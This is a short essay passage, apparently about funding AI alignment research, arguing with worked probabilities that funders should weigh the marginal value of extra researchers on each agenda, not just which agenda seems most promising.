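Overrating an agenda is much more dangerous when it determines where the money goes. The five researchers' belief in B was useful when it only kept them working on B. But suppose they tell a funder that B has an 80% chance of success, and the funder believes them and pays all ten people to work on it. If B would then succeed half the time, the field's chance of success drops from 70% to 50%.

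Correct ratings wouldn't be enough to prevent a bad decision, either. A funder who learned that A was the better agenda might give it everything. But with five people already on A, another five would raise the field's chance of success from 50% to 60% if they joined A, and to 70% if they worked on B. Funders who ask only which agenda is most promising, and not how much the next few researchers would add to each, will miss this even if everyone answers honestly.

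By the same arithmetic, a researcher can believe that B has only a 40% chance and that A has a better one, and still have good reason to stay on B because she is more useful there. Accurate odds might reduce her motivation, though nobody seems to have tested this on alignment researchers. But a funder can pay her to work on B without correcting her optimism, and get its own estimate of B's chances from scored forecasts and from people who work on something else.
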